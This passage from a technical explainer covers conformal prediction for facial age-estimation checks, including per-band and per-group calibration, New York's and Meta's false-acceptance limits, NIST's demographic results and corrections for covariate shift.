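To see why the guarantee holds, suppose a customer is 17. Their true age is in the reported set exactly when their score is at most the margin for ages 13 to 17. If their score is exchangeable with those of the calibration people in that band, the rank proof for split conformal prediction applies within the band, and coverage there is at least 1−α. The other bands' margins affect only whether ages in those bands are in the set. Because the proof ranks scores only within a band, the guarantee still holds if minors are more common among the customers than in the calibration set.

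### The bin-conditional method

Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2025), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, use this procedure for quantities that vary continuously and call the bands bins. They forecast the monthly number of deaths from conflict in each country, which is usually zero and occasionally enormous. If 85% of country-months had no deaths and every interval contained zero, marginal coverage could reach 90% even if the intervals contained the true number in only a third of the country-months with deaths.

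They also test the method on simulated data, with 5,000 cases for training, 2,500 for calibration and 2,500 for testing. The typical outcome ranges from 1 to about 7.4, depending on two inputs, and the errors grow in proportion to it. A single margin is therefore too wide for small outcomes and too narrow for large ones. They divide the calibration cases into four bins at the quartiles of the outcome, and repeat the test with two and six bins. They report that separate calibration brings coverage to the target in each bin, with slightly wider intervals, while the standard method has too much coverage in some ranges and too little in others.

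A forecaster who finds gaps confusing can join the pieces into one interval from the lowest age kept to the highest. Joining removes no ages, so coverage in each bin cannot fall. It also doesn't change any age-check decision, because the lowest and highest ages stay the same.

Randahl and colleagues leave the choice of bins to the user. Small bins give better control over the range of interest, but each needs enough people for a reliable quantile. More bins also tend to mean wider intervals and more gaps. Randahl and colleagues describe the cut-off simply as the 1−α quantile of the bin's scores. Without the "+1", coverage in a bin of 20 people would be only 86% when the target is 90%.

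When the score is absolute error, separate calibration does little to reduce the errors that matter most for a legal age limit, which are intervals entirely above an underage person's true age. In the earlier bell-curve population, calibrating on 17-year-olds alone raises their margin from 6.1 to 6.4 years and their coverage to 90%, but 9.1% still get such an interval, down from 10.5%.

### Calibrating on minors

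A shop that only wants to know whether a customer is under 18 can use a single band, all minors, and the estimated age itself as the score. For n calibration minors, the developer computes:

p = (1 + number of calibration minors estimated at least as old as the customer) / (n + 1)

The operator accepts the customer if p is at most α and refers them otherwise. A small p means that the model estimates few minors to be this old. The formula resembles the second p-value for conformal selection, except that n is the number of minors in the calibration set, not the size of the whole set. The rule therefore limits the share of minors who pass.

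Suppose there are 99 calibration minors, α is 5%, and the six highest estimates among them are 27.1, 25.0, 23.6, 22.8, 22.1 and 21.9. If a customer's estimate is 22.4, four minors have estimates at least as high, so p = 5/100 and the customer passes. If the estimate is 22.0, five do, so p = 6/100 and the customer has to show a document.

To prove the limit, suppose the new customer is a minor and exchangeable with the calibration minors. Rank all n+1 of them from the highest estimate to the lowest. Without ties, the customer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1, and p is their rank divided by n+1. Let m be α(n+1) rounded down. The customer passes only with a rank of m or better, so:

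false acceptance rate = m/(n+1) ≤ α

Ties can only lower the rate, because the formula counts every calibration minor with the same estimate against the customer.

The operator also doesn't need to compute a p-value at the checkout. A customer passes exactly when fewer than m minors in the calibration set have estimates at least as high as theirs, which means their estimate is above the m-th highest among those minors. In the example, m is 5 and the fifth-highest estimate is 22.1, so the operator accepts everyone with an estimate above 22.1. This is a Challenge-T rule in which the developer sets T from minors' estimates.

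An operator who also wants to refuse people can calibrate on adults in the same way. The operator counts the adults in the calibration set whose estimated age is no higher than the customer's, and refuses the customer if the resulting p-value is small enough. Most systems have a range of estimates in which neither p-value is small enough, and people in that range need a second check.

The limit applies to the average pass rate among minors like those in the calibration set. Suppose a developer calibrates on 100 people of each age from 8 to 17 with α = 5%. The limit allows about 50 of these 1,000 minors to pass, and if all 50 are 17, half of the 17-year-olds pass. To prevent this, the developer can set a separate limit for each age band.

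### Neyman–Pearson classification

Statisticians call this kind of problem Neyman–Pearson classification. The aim is to keep one type of mistake, here accepting minors, within a fixed limit while making the other type, turning away adults, as rare as possible. An ordinary classifier instead minimises the total number of mistakes, so on a website where 1% of visitors are minors, it could accept everyone and be right 99% of the time.

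By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule accepts the faces with the highest ratio of frequency among adults to frequency among minors. This ratio ranks faces in the same order as the probability that the person is an adult, whatever the share of minors on the website.

Estimated age usually ranks customers in a similar but not identical order. An estimate of 22 from a sharp picture is stronger evidence of adulthood than the same estimate from a blurred one, but a cut-off on estimated age treats them alike. A developer could rank customers by a predicted probability of being over 18, or by the lower bound from a quantile model. The counting formula and its proof stay the same. If the new ranking is better, the operator refers fewer adults at the same false acceptance rate.

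Neyman–Pearson methods often also provide a stricter guarantee that protects against an unlucky calibration set. With 99 calibration 17-year-olds and α = 15%, the ordinary conformal cut-off would leave between about 9% and 23% of 17-year-olds above it for 95% of calibration sets. A developer who wants the stricter guarantee picks a higher cut-off, so that this share stays within 15% for, say, 95% of sets. With 1,000 calibration 17-year-olds, the cut-off would be roughly the 130th-highest estimate instead of the 150th.

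### New York's limits

Under New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, social media platforms may show a user a personalised feed only after establishing that the user is an adult or obtaining a parent's consent, according to *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. The state's Attorney General released the final rules on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027.

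New York's age assurance rules set a separate limit on the false acceptance rate for each age group. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* reports that a method may pass at most 0.1% of minors aged 0 to 7, 1% at 8 to 13, 2% at 14 and 15, 8% at 16, and 15% at 17. Biometric Update's *New York's proposed age assurance rules 'clearest and smartest' to emerge* gave the same figures for the 2025 draft.

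Like the calibrated cut-off, each of these limits applies to minors of a given age, so it doesn't depend on the share of minors among a platform's users. A platform cannot use a marginal coverage figure to show that it complies.

An accredited third party must test and certify every method each year, and platforms must keep the results for at least ten years. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, platforms don't have to publish these results, so outside researchers may never learn how often minors of each age pass.

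### The limits in Meta's settlement

In August 2026, Meta settled a lawsuit in which US attorneys general alleged that features of Instagram and Facebook drive compulsive use. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* dates the resulting court judgment to 26 August. Meta must assess users' ages in every US state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) reproduces the accuracy clause, section II.A.6(a). It sets these limits on the share of minors whom a method takes for adults:

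| Method | Time after the settlement takes effect | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercially available | 1 year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own | 1 year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own | 2 years | 5% | 10% |

Meta cannot get the looser limits by copying a commercial product, because under the settlement its own method counts as commercially available if it uses the same or functionally identical technology. The looser limits therefore matter more for methods that use Meta's own data about its users than for an ordinary face estimator.

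The two texts are hard to compare because their age bands differ. New York's limits for 16- and 17-year-olds average 11.5% if there are equal numbers of each, so Meta's limit of 10% is slightly stricter for the two ages combined. But Meta's limit would allow 20% of 17-year-olds to pass if no 16-year-olds did. For 14- and 15-year-olds, New York's 2% is lower than either of Meta's figures.

### What the texts leave out of the count

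New York's false acceptance rate excludes people who fail or refuse to provide the requested data, as well as cases in which the method reaches no result. Meta's rate excludes circumvention, such as a boy holding his father's photograph up to the camera. Calibration could not cover such cases unless minors in the calibration set had used the same trick.

New York separately requires methods to detect at least 98% of circumvention attempts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objects that the detection rate depends on which tricks the tester tries and how often. For example, if a method detected every printed photograph but missed every deepfake, its score would depend on the proportion of each in the test.

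Leaving out inconclusive results can also change whether a method complies. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 17-year-olds, and the software accepts 140, rejects 560 and returns no result for 300. The false acceptance rate is 14% if the inconclusive results are counted and 20% if they are left out. New York's limit is 15%, so the software complies only if they are counted.

Much then depends on what counts as inconclusive. If the cut-off is 21 and a person's estimate is 19.5, the software has produced an age, but the operator can't accept it as proof of adulthood. Rescorla and Cooper (2025), in *Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) Comments*, found the draft rules unclear on this point. The draft's examples suggested that such a person counts as a minor, but they wanted the result to count as inconclusive.

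The answer matters because the draft rules also set a total accuracy minimum, which applied the same percentages to false acceptances and inconclusive results combined. At least one of a platform's methods had to meet it. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* confirms that the final rules still contain this minimum. If a method accepts 15% of 17-year-olds and refers the other 85%, counting the referrals as inconclusive gives a combined rate of 100%. Hardly any face estimator with a cut-off well above 18 could then meet the requirement. Rescorla and Cooper's proposal avoided this by deleting the total accuracy minimum.

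Inconclusive results can also let minors through. Under the final rules, a platform may presume that a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no actual knowledge that the user is a minor. A 17-year-old who gets in this way doesn't count as a false acceptance. If the total accuracy minimum still works as it did in the draft, it keeps this loophole fairly small, because the platform would have to offer at least one method that is inconclusive for no more than 15% of 17-year-olds.

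A limit on the error rate of one method or one attempt is also weaker than a limit on the whole check. If a 17-year-old can try two methods that each pass 15% of 17-year-olds, and the methods' errors are independent, the chance of passing at least one is 28%. Two face estimators would probably make less independent errors, since both analyze the same face. The Knight-Georgetown Institute therefore wants tests of the whole sequence of methods. Repeated selfies raise a similar problem, and the Meta settlement calls for limits on the number of attempts.

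Neither text limits how many adults a method may wrongly reject, though New York requires testers to measure how often this happens, and both texts give rejected adults a right of appeal. A method that rejected everybody would satisfy every limit on false acceptance. New York's Attorney General argued that platforms have their own reasons to let adults in, but Rescorla and Cooper reply that platforms also weigh the cost of offering more methods.

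### How many minors the limits require

With n calibration minors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1). If that is larger than the limit, the operator can't accept anyone. For a limit of 0.1%, a developer needs at least 999 calibration minors.

Testing the finished system requires a separate set of minors. If a method's true false acceptance rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of no errors in N independent tests would be 0.999 to the power N. This falls to 5% at N = 2,995, so about 3,000 tests without an error show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. The same calculations for the other limits give:

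| Limit | Where it applies | Fewest calibration minors | Error-free tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | New York, ages 0–7 | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1% | New York, ages 8–13 | 99 | 299 |
| 2% | New York, ages 14–15 | 49 | 149 |
| 8% | New York, age 16 | 12 | 36 |
| 15% | New York, age 17 | 6 | 19 |
| 3% | Meta, commercial methods, ages 13–15 | 33 | 99 |
| 10% | Meta, commercial methods, ages 16–17 | 9 | 29 |

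The minimum calibration sample sizes are far too small in practice. With six 17-year-olds, the cut-off is just above the highest of their six estimates. The false acceptance rate is then 14% on average, but it exceeds the 15% limit for 38% of possible calibration sets and exceeds 30% for about one set in eight.

A good method can also fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate at ages 0 to 7 is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 3,000 tests. Allowing one error requires testing about 4,700 children. At age 17 errors are inevitable, but if no more than about 130 of 1,000 people pass, a tester can still conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 15%.

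New York's draft did not give sample sizes. It called for statistically significant results with a high confidence level and a low margin of error, and it used the state's population as a baseline. Rescorla and Cooper point out that the size of the state's population hardly affects how many people a tester needs, and that statistical significance applies to testing hypotheses, not to measuring a rate. They suggest setting a margin of error and a confidence level.

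A single margin would not suit all five bands. A margin of one percentage point is reasonable at age 17 and requires a sample of about 4,900 people at 95% confidence, but it is ten times the limit for ages 0 to 7. A simpler rule would require the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the limit in each band.

### A cut-off for all five bands

A platform in New York doesn't know which band a new user belongs to, so it must allow for all five. It computes a p-value from the calibration minors in each band and accepts the user only if every p-value is within that band's limit. Each band has its own cut-off on estimated age, so in practice the platform uses the highest of the five.

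Suppose a model's estimates in each band follow a bell curve with the invented averages and standard deviations below, and the calibration sets are large:

| True age | Limit | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Cut-off needed | False acceptance rate at 21.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.1% | 4.5 | 2.7 | 12.8 | 0% |
| 8–13 | 1% | 11.6 | 2.6 | 17.6 | 0.01% |
| 14–15 | 2% | 15.8 | 2.2 | 20.3 | 0.9% |
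| 16 | 8% | 17.4 | 2.3 | 20.6 | 5.9% |
| 17 | 15% | 18.4 | 2.5 | 21.0 | 15% |

The cut-off has to be 21.0 because of the 17-year-olds, even though their limit is the most generous. The 0.1% limit for young children doesn't affect the cut-off, because the model almost never mistakes a seven-year-old for an adult. The developer still has to test thousands of young children to show that the model meets this limit.

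Suppose the average estimate is 19.25 at age 18, 21.0 at age 20 and 25.6 at age 25, with standard deviations of 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 years. The platform then has to refer 75% of 18-year-olds, half of 20-year-olds and 6% of 25-year-olds. If the developer has only 1,000 people aged 17 in the calibration set and wants to be 95% confident of staying within the limit, the cut-off rises to 21.2 and the platform has to refer 53% of 20-year-olds.

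Real rejection rates can be similar. Rescorla and Cooper cite an Australian government trial in which Yoti's face estimator wrongly rejected 53% of 18-year-olds, 50% of 19-year-olds and 32% of 20-year-olds, but nobody aged 22 or over. They also report that even the best algorithms in NIST's evaluation estimated more than 25% of 17-year-olds to be at least 18. A cut-off of 18 would therefore not meet New York's 15% limit, at least on NIST's photographs.

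With a real algorithm, the limit for a younger age band can determine the cut-off instead. At T = 25 in NIST's first round, roc-000 passed 17-year-olds at a rate comfortably within New York's limit, but it also passed 2.0% of 14-year-olds. If it passed more 15-year-olds than 14-year-olds, as one would expect, it exceeded the 2% limit for the two ages combined. A platform that checked only the rate at 17 would have missed this. Newer algorithms have lower error rates, so this result is more useful for deciding how to test than for judging current products.

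### Differences within a band

Calibrating by band guarantees an average error rate for each band, but the rate is higher for people nearest 18. In the example, suppose the average estimate rises steadily from 17.9 on a person's 17th birthday to 18.85 just before their 18th. At a cut-off of 21.0, about 11% of people who have just turned 17 pass, compared with about 19% of those about to turn 18.

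A tester could therefore get a low rate by recruiting people who turned 17 recently, without breaking a rule that specifies only their age in years. Recording dates of birth and spreading the tests evenly over the year would prevent this. The developer could also calibrate only on people in the last few weeks before their 18th birthday. In the example, a cut-off of 21.4 brings the rate for this group down to 15%, but the platform would then have to refer 56% of 20-year-olds instead of half.

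Wider bands leave more room for such differences. New York's 1% limit covers the six ages from 8 to 13. With equal numbers at each age, it would still be met if 6% of 13-year-olds passed and none of the younger children did. Whether Meta's 10% limit for ages 16 and 17 is met also depends on how many people of each age the tester includes. With the estimates in the example, a test group with four 16-year-olds for every 17-year-old would meet the limit at a cut-off of about 20.65, even though 18% of the 17-year-olds would pass.

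In its comments on the New York draft, the NYC Health Department (2025) warned of large differences in false positive rates by sex, ethnicity and image quality as well as by actual age. A developer can split the age bands further by sex or ethnicity, but then needs enough minors in the calibration set for every combination.

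## Calibrating separately by demographic group

Suppose one demographic group makes up 80% of a website's customers, and 93% of that group's intervals contain the true age. For the other 20% of customers, only 78% do. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 78% = 90%. The operator can truthfully advertise 90% coverage, although an interval is about three times as likely to miss the true age of someone in the smaller group.

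This can happen when everyone gets the same margin but the model makes larger errors on some people. For example, suppose the signed errors follow bell curves centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2.76 years in the larger group, A, and 4.08 years in the smaller group, B. A shared margin of 5.0 years then gives these two coverage rates.

### NIST's results by sex and region of birth

Hanaoka and colleagues compare 12 groups in the application photographs, women and men from each of six regions: East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia, South-East Asia and South Asia. The records contain each person's country of birth but not their ethnicity, so the researchers use country of birth as a stand-in. They chose 34 countries where it is a fairly reliable guide to ethnicity, such as Ethiopia, Poland and Japan, and left out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents,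 such as France and the United States. The method can't show differences between ethnic groups within a country, such as Hausa and Yoruba people in Nigeria.

The researchers decided against grouping people by skin tone. Skin tone is hard to judge from a photograph because the lighting and camera settings are usually unknown. It is also only one of many features, such as cheekbones and eyebrows, that an algorithm might respond to.

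Biometric Update's average acceptance rates for 24-year-olds at T = 25 come from these application photographs. Averaged across algorithms, they ranged from about 51% for Eastern European women to 70% for East African men. On border photographs, the range was about 47% to 80%. A perfect estimator would refer all of these customers, so a high rate means that the algorithms often overestimate a group's ages.

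An individual algorithm's results can differ much more between groups. Neurotechnology-000 accepted 38% of South Asian women aged 24 and 99% of West African men of the same age. Even at age 30, it referred 41% of South Asian women but fewer than 1% of West African men.

For 17-year-olds, a high acceptance rate means more false acceptances. The table shows NIST's results at T = 25 on application photographs:

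| Algorithm | Average of 12 groups | Highest group | Lowest group | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idemia-001 | 2.4% | West African women, 9% | Eastern European men, 0% | 0.55 |
| dermalog-001 | 13.4% | Eastern European women, 31% | Eastern European men, 4% | 0.33 |
| cvut-001 | 14.8% | East African women, 46% | Eastern European men, 3% | 0.50 |
| neurotechnology-001 | 16.9% | East Asian men, 37% | Eastern European men, 6% | 0.32 |
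| neurotechnology-000 | 35.3% | West African men, 84% | Eastern European men, 6% | 0.41 |
| hzailu-001 | 52.2% | South Asian men, 68% | East Asian men, 34% | 0.13 |

Cvut-001, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, accepted an average of just under 15% of 17-year-olds, which is within New York's limit, but it accepted almost half of the East African girls.

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if only one group has a rate above zero. It measures differences relative to the average, so it can be misleading on its own. Hzailu-001 has the lowest coefficient in the table but accepted at least a third of the 17-year-olds in every group, while Idemia-001 has the highest but accepted no more than 9% in any group.

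Most algorithms accept girls more often than boys. Among 14- to 17-year-olds, yoti-001 accepted 9.0% of girls and 1.2% of boys, but neurotechnology-000 accepted 17.8% of girls and 24.8% of boys. An operator therefore can't assume that a group with high error rates under one algorithm will also have them under another, as NIST points out in its summary.

An update can also help one group and not another. Neurotechnology-001 cut the acceptance rate for 17-year-old West African men from 84% to 10%, but the rate for East Asian men stayed at about 37%.

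In May 2026, Biometric Update reported that demographic differences were shrinking among the newest algorithms. Its analysis of the November results compared the groups with the highest and lowest mean signed errors at each age from 14 to 52. Innovatrics-004 had the smallest average gap, 2.0 years. Shufti-001 had a gap of 3.3 years, up from 2.5 for the developer's previous algorithm, although its average bias was lower.

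Even a two-year difference in mean error can make coverage unequal between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have mean signed errors of +1 and −1 year, both with a standard deviation of 3 years. A shared 95% lower bound on age needs a margin of 5.2 years. That bound exceeds the true age of 8% of people in one group and 2% in the other.

### A margin for each group

If the operator knows which group each customer belongs to, the developer can use Mondrian calibration with demographic groups as the categories. The developer chooses the groups before looking at the calibration scores and computes a margin for each one, as with bands of true age. The operator then applies the margin for the customer's group. Because only one margin applies to each customer, the operator does not have to test every possible age, and the interval has no gaps.

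As with age bands, the rank proof applies within each group. If a group has n people in the calibration set, its coverage is at least 1−α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). This holds even if a group makes up 20% of the calibration set but half of the customers.

The table below shows how separate margins change the example when the calibration sets are large. Its last two columns hold if errors have the same distribution at every age and the operator accepts customers whose lower bound is at least 18.

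| Calibration | Group | Margin in years | Coverage | 17-year-olds accepted | 24-year-olds referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | A | 5.0 | 93% | 1.5% | 36% |
| Shared | B | 5.0 | 78% | 7.1% | 40% |
| Separate | A | 4.5 | 90% | 2.2% | 30% |
| Separate | B | 6.7 | 90% | 2.9% | 57% |

Calibrating each group separately needs more data. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, warn that the results vary a lot when there are many groups or when some are small. If a developer splits a calibration set of 1,200 people into 12 groups of 100 and aims for 90% coverage in each, there is about an even chance that at least one group has coverage below 85%.

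Calibrating separately can therefore move a group's coverage further from the 90% target. With 100 calibration people in a group, the random choice of those people typically shifts its coverage from 90% by about three percentage points. A separate margin is usually worse than a shared one that would give the group 89% coverage, but much better than one that would give it 78%.

A better score can reduce the need to calibrate groups separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in conformal prediction. If a model overestimates the ages of East African men by two years on average in the training data, the developer can subtract two years from its estimates for that group and then calibrate everyone together. This method uses the whole calibration set to compute a single margin, but it guarantees only marginal coverage.

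### Groups that overlap

Calibrating each of NIST's 12 groups separately also guarantees coverage for women overall and for East Africans overall, because each of these populations is made up of whole groups. But splitting the groups further by three levels of picture quality and by whether the person wears glasses makes 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, many of them with few people.

One solution is to calibrate separately for the 13 broader groups instead: two sexes, six regions, three quality levels, and people with and without glasses. The operator then uses the largest margin among the four groups that a customer belongs to. Coverage is at least 90% in all 13 groups, but often higher than necessary.

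Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, avoid much of this excess by calculating the margin as a sum:

margin = b₀ + b₁ (if a woman) + b₂ (if East African) + b₃ (if wearing glasses) + …

Minimising the pinball loss from conformalized quantile regression gives the numbers b. With a 90% target, about 10% of women have scores above their margins, and the same holds for East Africans and people with glasses, so one calculation sets the coverage of all these groups.

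To make the guarantee exact, the method includes the new customer in the calculation. For each possible age, it computes the score that the customer would have at that age, recalculates the margin with this score included, and keeps the age if the score is no larger than the margin. The age estimator itself stays the same. If the calibration people and the customer are independent draws from the same population, coverage is at least 1−α in every group on the list. If the scores also vary continuously, coverage exceeds 1−α by at most:

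d / ((n+1) × the group's share of the population)

where n is the size of the whole calibration set and d is the number of separate terms in the sum. The 13 groups need only ten terms, because anyone who is not a woman is a man, for example. With 1,000 calibration people, the excess for a region with a sixth of the population is at most six percentage points. Mondrian calibration by region alone would limit it to 0.6 points, but would guarantee nothing for the other groups.

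*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) also requires correct coverage at each margin size within a group. Suppose half of the women get a margin of four years, with 84% coverage, and the other half get eight years, with 96%. Women as a group have 90% coverage, but the narrower intervals are less reliable than the wider ones, even though they look more precise.

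To correct this, their algorithm rounds the margins to a fixed list of values. It finds a group and a margin at which coverage is far from the target, adjusts the margin for those people, and repeats until the remaining errors are small. The resulting guarantee, called multivalid coverage, is that for most calibration sets, coverage is close to the target for each combination of group and margin, with a larger tolerance for combinations with few people. Gibbs and colleagues instead guarantee at least the target coverage in each group, but only on average over calibration sets and over the margins within the group.

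Both methods protect only the groups the developer lists. Suppose a population has equal numbers of East African women, East African men, other women and other men. If coverage is 80% for East African women and other men, and 100% for East African men and other women, then women, men, East Africans and non-East Africans all have 90% coverage. A developer who wants 90% coverage for East African women has to list them as a group.

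### Finding out a customer's group

Photographs in a calibration set can come with records of sex and country of birth, but a new customer's photograph does not, so the operator has to ask for the customer's group, infer it or do without it.

Asking customers for their group is simple, but many will not want to state their ethnicity to buy wine, and they can lie. If a 17-year-old in group B claims to belong to group A, they pass with an estimated age of 22.5 instead of 24.7. Their chance of passing rises from 2.9% to 8.7%, which is higher than it would be with the shared margin.

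Inferring the group from the face prevents people from lying about their group but introduces classification errors. Suppose a classifier puts 20% of group B in group A and 5% of group A in group B. If the developer computed the margins from the true groups, one in five people in group B gets group A's margin, which is too small for group B. Coverage in group B falls from 90% to about 87% if the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in estimated age.

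Errors in estimating age and in classifying ethnicity may well be related, since a blurred picture makes both harder to judge. In the worst case, the classifier would misclassify everyone in group B whose age error is between 4.5 and 6.7 years, the people who need the larger margin. Coverage in group B would then be 73%, lower than with a shared margin.

The developer can restore a guarantee by running the same classifier on the calibration faces and calibrating separately for each predicted group. Coverage is then 90% within each predicted group, but not necessarily within each true group. In the example, if the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the age errors, coverage is 85% among people who truly belong to group B. An auditor who checks coverage by true group will find this shortfall, even though the calibration worked as intended.

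An operator can avoid asking customers for their group or classifying them by giving everyone the widest interval that any group would get. This guarantees at least 90% coverage in each group. In the example, everyone gets a margin of 6.7 years, and the share of 24-year-olds in group A who need a document rises from 36% with the shared margin to 60%. With 12 groups, the one with the largest errors determines the margin for all the others.

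### The dispute over equal coverage

Romano, Barber and colleagues (2020), in *With Malice Toward None*, propose equalized coverage, a fairness standard that requires the same coverage for every protected group. A 90% interval is then as reliable for a customer in group B as for one in group A. If the model is less accurate for group B, users can see this from the wider intervals.

However, wider intervals lead to more referrals. In the table, separate calibration makes coverage equal, but 57% of 24-year-olds in group B need a document, compared with 30% in group A. With the shared margin, the difference is four percentage points.

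Cresswell and colleagues tested how equalized coverage affects people's decisions. They ran randomised trials on three classification tasks, none of them about age, in which participants chose one answer from a fixed list. A control group worked without help, while the others saw a set of likely answers from a model. The sets came from ordinary conformal prediction, Mondrian calibration by group, or a method that fixes the average set size. All three methods used the same model and aimed for the same overall coverage.

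The researchers measured how much the sets improved accuracy for each group of examples in the data, and defined disparate impact as the largest difference in improvement between any two groups. For example, if accuracy rose by eight percentage points for the group that improved most and three for the group that improved least, disparate impact would be five points.

Cresswell and colleagues found that prediction sets can help some groups more than others, and that equalizing coverage widened this difference compared with ordinary conformal prediction. They explain that people benefit most from small sets, but to equalize coverage, Mondrian calibration has to enlarge the sets for the harder group and can shrink them for the easier one. They therefore recommend making the sets the same size in all groups.

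The size of these effects doesn't carry over to an automatic age check, where software compares the interval with the legal age and nobody chooses an answer. The trials are more relevant to a shop where a cashier sees the interval and decides whether to ask for ID. Width still matters in the automatic check, because a wider interval is more likely to include the legal age.

The argument against equal widths is that they expose one group's minors to more risk. When the score is the absolute error, equal widths require a shared margin. In the example, the shared margin lets 7.1% of 17-year-olds in group B pass, compared with 1.5% in group A. With separate margins, the rates are 2.9% in group B and 2.2% in group A. If the purpose of the law is to protect minors, this difference should weigh more than extra document checks for adults. That is easier to accept if the second check is quick and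 the adults have documents, since referring an adult without a passport or driving licence can amount to refusing them.

The operator can't remove both differences by choosing better cut-offs. In both groups, the average estimates for 17- and 24-year-olds are seven years apart, but that is 2.5 standard deviations in group A and 1.7 in group B. The estimates of minors and adults therefore overlap more in group B. If the operator sets the cut-offs so that 5% of 17-year-olds pass in each group, 19% of 24-year-olds in group A and 47% in group B need a document.

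Only a model with smaller errors on group B can reduce both false acceptances and referrals for that group. Training on more photographs of the group might help. Hanaoka and colleagues note that face recognition error rates also vary by country of birth, which researchers attribute to too few training pictures of some ethnicities, but Hanaoka and colleagues don't show that the uneven errors in age estimation have the same cause.

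### Crossing groups with age bands

Equal coverage across groups doesn't ensure coverage at each true age. Suppose women and men both have the same distribution of ages and errors as the earlier bell-curve population. Separate calibration gives each sex a margin of 6.1 years and 90% coverage, but 10.5% of 17-year-olds of each sex still get an interval entirely above their true age.

Conversely, calibrating only by age doesn't control the error rate within each demographic group, as the results for cvut-001 show. To control the error rate for 17-year-old East African girls, a developer has to calibrate on that group separately, or at least include it in one of the methods for overlapping groups.

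New York's five age bands and NIST's 12 groups make 60 combinations. Each needs enough calibration minors for the operator to be able to accept anyone at all:

| Age band | Limit | Fewest calibration minors per group | For 12 groups | Error-free tests for 12 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.1% | 999 | 11,988 | 35,940 |
| 8–13 | 1% | 99 | 1,188 | 3,588 |
| 14–15 | 2% | 49 | 588 | 1,788 |
| 16 | 8% | 12 | 144 | 432 |
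| 17 | 15% | 6 | 72 | 228 |
| Total | | 1,165 | 13,980 | 41,976 |

The developer needs about 14,000 minors for calibration, and a tester needs another 42,000 to show with 95% confidence that each combination is within its limit, assuming no errors occur. Finding this many would be difficult because few collections record both the exact age and the ethnicity of so many children.

About 86% of the minors in the calibration set would be under eight, although age estimators rarely mistake such young children for adults. Only 72 would be 17, the age at which most false acceptances occur. With six 17-year-olds in each group, about four or five of the 12 groups would exceed the 15% limit by chance. A developer needs hundreds of 17-year-olds from every group to set reliable cut-offs at that age.

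Alternatively, the developer can calibrate the youngest children together and separate the demographic groups only from age eight. This lowers the minimum sample size from 13,980 to 2,991, but gives up the separate coverage guarantee for each group of younger children. The developer can recruit more 16- and 17-year-olds instead.

The method of Gibbs and colleagues, applied to 17-year-olds alone with the estimated age as the score, can limit false acceptance for each sex and each region using seven terms instead of 12 separate cut-offs. But it would not guarantee the limit for East African girls, the group that cvut-001 accepted most often, unless the developer added them to the list of groups.

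## When the people checked differ from the calibration data

A developer calibrates on the photographs it could collect, but the operator checks whoever visits the website. The guarantees so far assume that these two sets of people are exchangeable, at least within an age band or a demographic group. If they are not, intervals with 90% coverage on the calibration set may not reach 90% on the customers. How far coverage falls and what the developer can do about it depend on what has changed.

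### Worse pictures

Suppose the intervals contain the true age for 95% of people photographed in good light and 70% of people photographed in poor light. If 80% of the calibration pictures are well lit, overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. With the same model and margin, coverage drops to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75% on a website where most customers take selfies in the evening and only 20% of the pictures are well lit.

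Statisticians call this covariate shift. The mix of pictures changes, but people whose pictures look alike still have the same distribution of ages. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for it by counting some calibration faces more than others. The weight of a face is:

weight = frequency of such pictures among customers / their frequency in the calibration set

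In the example, a poorly lit picture has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a well-lit one has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The developer then finds the margin in three steps:

1. Add up the weights of all the calibration faces and the new customer.
2. Sort the calibration scores from smallest to largest, and add up their weights in that order until the sum reaches a share 1−α of the total.
3. Use the score at that point as the margin.

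The total includes the customer's weight, but the running sum never does, because the method treats the customer's unknown score as infinitely large. The customer's weight replaces the "+1" in the ordinary formula, and with equal weights the two methods give the same margin.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that weighted intervals have at least the target coverage among the new customers. In the ordinary rank proof, the customer is equally likely to have any of the n+1 scores. After a covariate shift, the probability of each score is proportional to that score's weight, so the developer must use a weighted quantile.

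The table continues the example. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero in each kind of light, that the original margin was 5.0 years and that the calibration set is large.

| Calibration | Margin in good light | Margin in poor light | Coverage with 80% good light | Coverage with 20% good light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 5.0 | 5.0 | 90% | 75% |
| Weighted for 20% good light | 7.4 | 7.4 | 97% | 90% |
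| Separate for each kind of light | 4.2 | 7.9 | 90% | 90% |

Weighting the calibration data restores coverage for one particular mix of pictures. Calibrating separately for each kind of lighting maintains coverage for any mix, provided the developer can tell the two kinds apart and has enough calibration faces in each.

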